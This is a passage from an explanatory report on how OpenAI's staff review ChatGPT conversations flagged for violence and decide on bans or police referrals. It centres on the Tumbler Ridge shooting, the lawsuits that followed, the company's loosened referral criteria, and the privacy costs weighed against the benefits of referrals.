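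Even for breast screening, the best evidence is narrow. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced readers. The trial also covered only one round of screening, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. If radiologists there grow careless with low-risk scans, their mistakes should show up in the interval cancer figures, but only a year or two later.

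## ChatGPT conversations flagged for violence and reviewed by staff

People who review ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence may learn of a missed case only from the news, whereas radiologists eventually learn of many of the cancers they missed through cancer registries. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had flagged and banned her account eight months earlier without telling the police.

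### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a three-stage process. Software first searches users' messages and behavior for possible violations, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behavior, and decides whether to dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on. Staff further investigate the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm and rate the risk against structured criteria.

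OpenAI can respond in several ways:

| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| End the chat, then pause the account if it happens repeatedly | The user seems fixated on violence (announced October 2026) | The user |
| Ban the user | A serious violation of the rules | The user, who can appeal |
| Notify a parent | A teen with a linked account shows acute distress, or loses the account over violence | The parent |
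| Notify a trusted contact | An adult may need support (planned as of April 2026) | A person the user chose |
| Refer the case to the police | An imminent and credible risk to other people | The police |

Staff who review ChatGPT conversations flagged for violence have to judge what a person might do, whereas reviewers in most of the systems described so far judge whether a machine's output is acceptable. The software flags a conversation, including the user's own words, and that conversation can be alarming even if ChatGPT correctly refused every request.

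Staff also review the conversation after ChatGPT has replied, so they can't take back an answer. They can only cut off the user's access or warn somebody. Stopping harmful answers in time depends on the model's own refusals and, under the October plan, on software that ends the chat.

### Telling a parent or a friend

Notifying a parent involves someone who knows the teenager and is much less intrusive than a police visit. OpenAI introduced parental controls in fall 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also told them when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). Vidhya Ramalingam, whose violence prevention organization Moonshot advised OpenAI on the notices,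 calls them a critical first step, but only one of many measures teenagers will need.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the distress alerts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts and received no alerts. The result doesn't show whether the software missed these conversations or reviewers dismissed them. The test covered distress, not threats to others, so the violence notices may work better.

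Adults have fewer options. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The trusted contact would give those users someone outside the company who might help, if they had named one in advance.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

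OpenAI banned the account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed that staff had reviewed the account for rule violations and possible referral to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time.

Van Rootselaar also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date Van Rootselaar opened the account or describe what she wrote there.

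On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself, CKOM reported. About 25 other people were injured.

The next day, OpenAI staff met a representative of the British Columbia government, as arranged weeks before, to discuss opening an office in Canada. A day later the company asked the province for a police contact. According to a provincial statement quoted by Global News, OpenAI did not tell anyone in government that it might have evidence about the shooting.

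OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban and the second account. It has also confirmed that it considered alerting the police but decided not to refer the case. The Journal's unnamed sources described the content of the messages and the disagreement among employees.

### Which step failed

The software flagged the first account and people read the messages, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. The failure came when the company decided whether to refer the account to the police, using a threshold it now considers too high. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current rules. Detection failed later, when the system for catching returning users missed the second account.

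The old threshold was also hard for OpenAI's staff to apply, because whether a threat is credible depends partly on whether the person can get a weapon, which the police are much better placed to find out. The Journal reported that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers could read the messages but presumably didn't know about the guns, and the police didn't know about the messages.

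The ban cut off one account without bringing the two kinds of knowledge together. After that, OpenAI could no longer see what that user was doing unless it recognized her when she came back.

OpenAI could certainly have told the police something they didn't know, but nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. The police might have removed guns from the home again, or they might have visited once more and found no grounds to act.

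A lawsuit in California raises the possibility that reviewers can also undo a correct automatic decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI failed to warn those people or suspend his access, which implies that the deactivation didn't last. If her allegations are true, human review made the outcome worse.

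### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referral. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent. Mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts helped rewrite the criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. In the letter, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's thresholds.

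O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of February 26, which puts some of it before the shooting. The criteria may therefore already have been changing while Van Rootselaar's case was in the company's records. In the letter, she doesn't mention any review of old bans under the new criteria. Such a review would be a sensible routine for any system that changes its threshold, since the old cases are on file and staff have already read them once.

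In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter, a breakdown by country, or the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges. The total shows that OpenAI now refers cases to police regularly, but the company also didn't report how many referrals turned out to be warranted, so the figure doesn't show how well it chooses them.

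OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. One concerns a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around June 20 and his case isn't one of the third quarter's 200. He has to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

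The other report covers a cyberstalking case in Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes what may be the same case, in which a man typed out detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend and his arrest plausibly prevented harm. Such a case would probably have met the old threshold too, so it's weak evidence for the looser one.

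Some of the newest measures apply regardless of a user's intent. Under changes announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks. Teenagers will get no practical information about weapons or security systems, even if a question looks harmless, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. These are fixed rules, so nobody has to guess what a user is planning, but they will also affect a student writing about a historical massacre.

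### How many people do the reviewing

OpenAI hasn't said how many reviewers it has. In August 2025 it described them as "a small team", in a passage Al-Sibai quotes. Its longer account from April 2026 describes their training and the limits on their access to users' data, but not how many cases each reviewer handles or how long cases typically wait.

The omission matters because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Even a tiny false-positive rate would produce thousands of flags a week (see the section on thresholds), and a small team would have to rush or let cases wait. In June 2025, about a dozen employees reportedly discussed a single account. That decision was clearly not rushed, but the company couldn't give many accounts that much attention.

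### The case against more referrals

People tell ChatGPT things they might not tell anyone else. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Many others presumably use it to vent anger or write violent fiction. Flagging more conversations means strangers read more of these messages, and most of the extra messages will come from people who were never going to hurt anyone. Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it reviewed conversations and might report threats to the police.

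A needless referral to the police does more harm than a needless review by staff. Officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or of a novelist whose fiction was flagged. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families. The complaint by the Brazilian farmer's lawyer points to another problem. OpenAI's reviewers read a message in context, but the police may receive only part of the conversation, and a line from a role-play looks very different without the rest.

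Users may also stop confiding in ChatGPT. Someone with violent thoughts who expects a police visit could switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors, and OpenAI would lose the chance to notice them or calm them down. This is plausible but hard to test, because messages that people decide not to write don't appear in the data.

### The case for more referrals

Seven families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. They claim that OpenAI knew eight months ahead that the shooter was planning the attack, was negligent in not alerting the police, and had given her a dangerously defective product, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that 30 more people, including teachers and students from the school, sued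 in September. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

The public evidence shows that some OpenAI employees feared real violence, but not that the company knew of a plan. There was a case for a referral even without proof of that knowledge, because the company had judged the messages serious enough for a ban, and trained people who had read them reportedly wanted to call the police. Without convicting anyone, a referral passes the decision to people who can check for weapons, look up past incidents and talk to the family.

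One weakness of the argument is that a ban is a much smaller step than a referral. OpenAI bans people for many kinds of violation, and it hasn't published how many bans involve violence. If thousands a month do, referring them all would swamp the police with cases like the false alarms that Axelsson's security officer learned to ignore.

Canadian officials have sided with the families. Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives in February, were disappointed that the company brought no new safety measures, and warned that they might regulate. Altman apologized in April for not alerting the police, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Eby later accused the company of walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames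 OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many needless police visits one prevented attack is worth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and that the police would stop one in five of the real attackers referred to them. A referral is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.5 percent:

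*p × 0.2 × 1,000 > 1 − p*

At that threshold, about 199 of every 200 people referred would be harmless, and the police would make roughly 1,000 visits for each attack they prevented. Many people would accept that to save eight lives. But a 0.5 percent risk is far below "credible and imminent", and a reviewer can't reliably distinguish it from a 0.05 percent risk by reading chat messages.

### Figures that would settle the factual part

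The most useful data would show whether the police found a real threat, found none or couldn't tell after each referral. OpenAI would need to separate the referrals that met the old criteria from those that met only the looser ones, because disagreement about the looser criteria is about the second group. Suppose 150 of 200 referrals involved real threats, a precision of 75 percent. If 100 of the 200 met the old criteria and 95 of those involved real threats, then the looser criteria added 100 referrals, of which only 55 involved real threats.

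Precision doesn't measure missed cases. To find those, someone would have to count the violent crimes committed by people whose accounts OpenAI had flagged but not referred, much as screening programs count interval cancers. Tumbler Ridge is one such case, and the public doesn't know whether there are others. Counting them would require the police to check suspects' names against OpenAI's records, which would raise privacy concerns. An easier substitute would be to have independent experts judge a random sample of the cases that OpenAI's reviewers dismissed.

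The number of flagged conversations and bans for violence would show how many more people a looser rule would affect, and the time from flag to decision would show whether reviewers have time to think.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation and 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't list the number of referrals for violence. The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will discuss how effective its safeguards are and include "relevant data", but as Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to any particular figures.

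Canada's AI safety institute has access to OpenAI's protocols and is preparing a report, and British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the shooting. The protocols should show what reviewers are supposed to do with a case like Van Rootselaar's, but measuring how often reviewers get such cases right would require the case records and the police outcomes.
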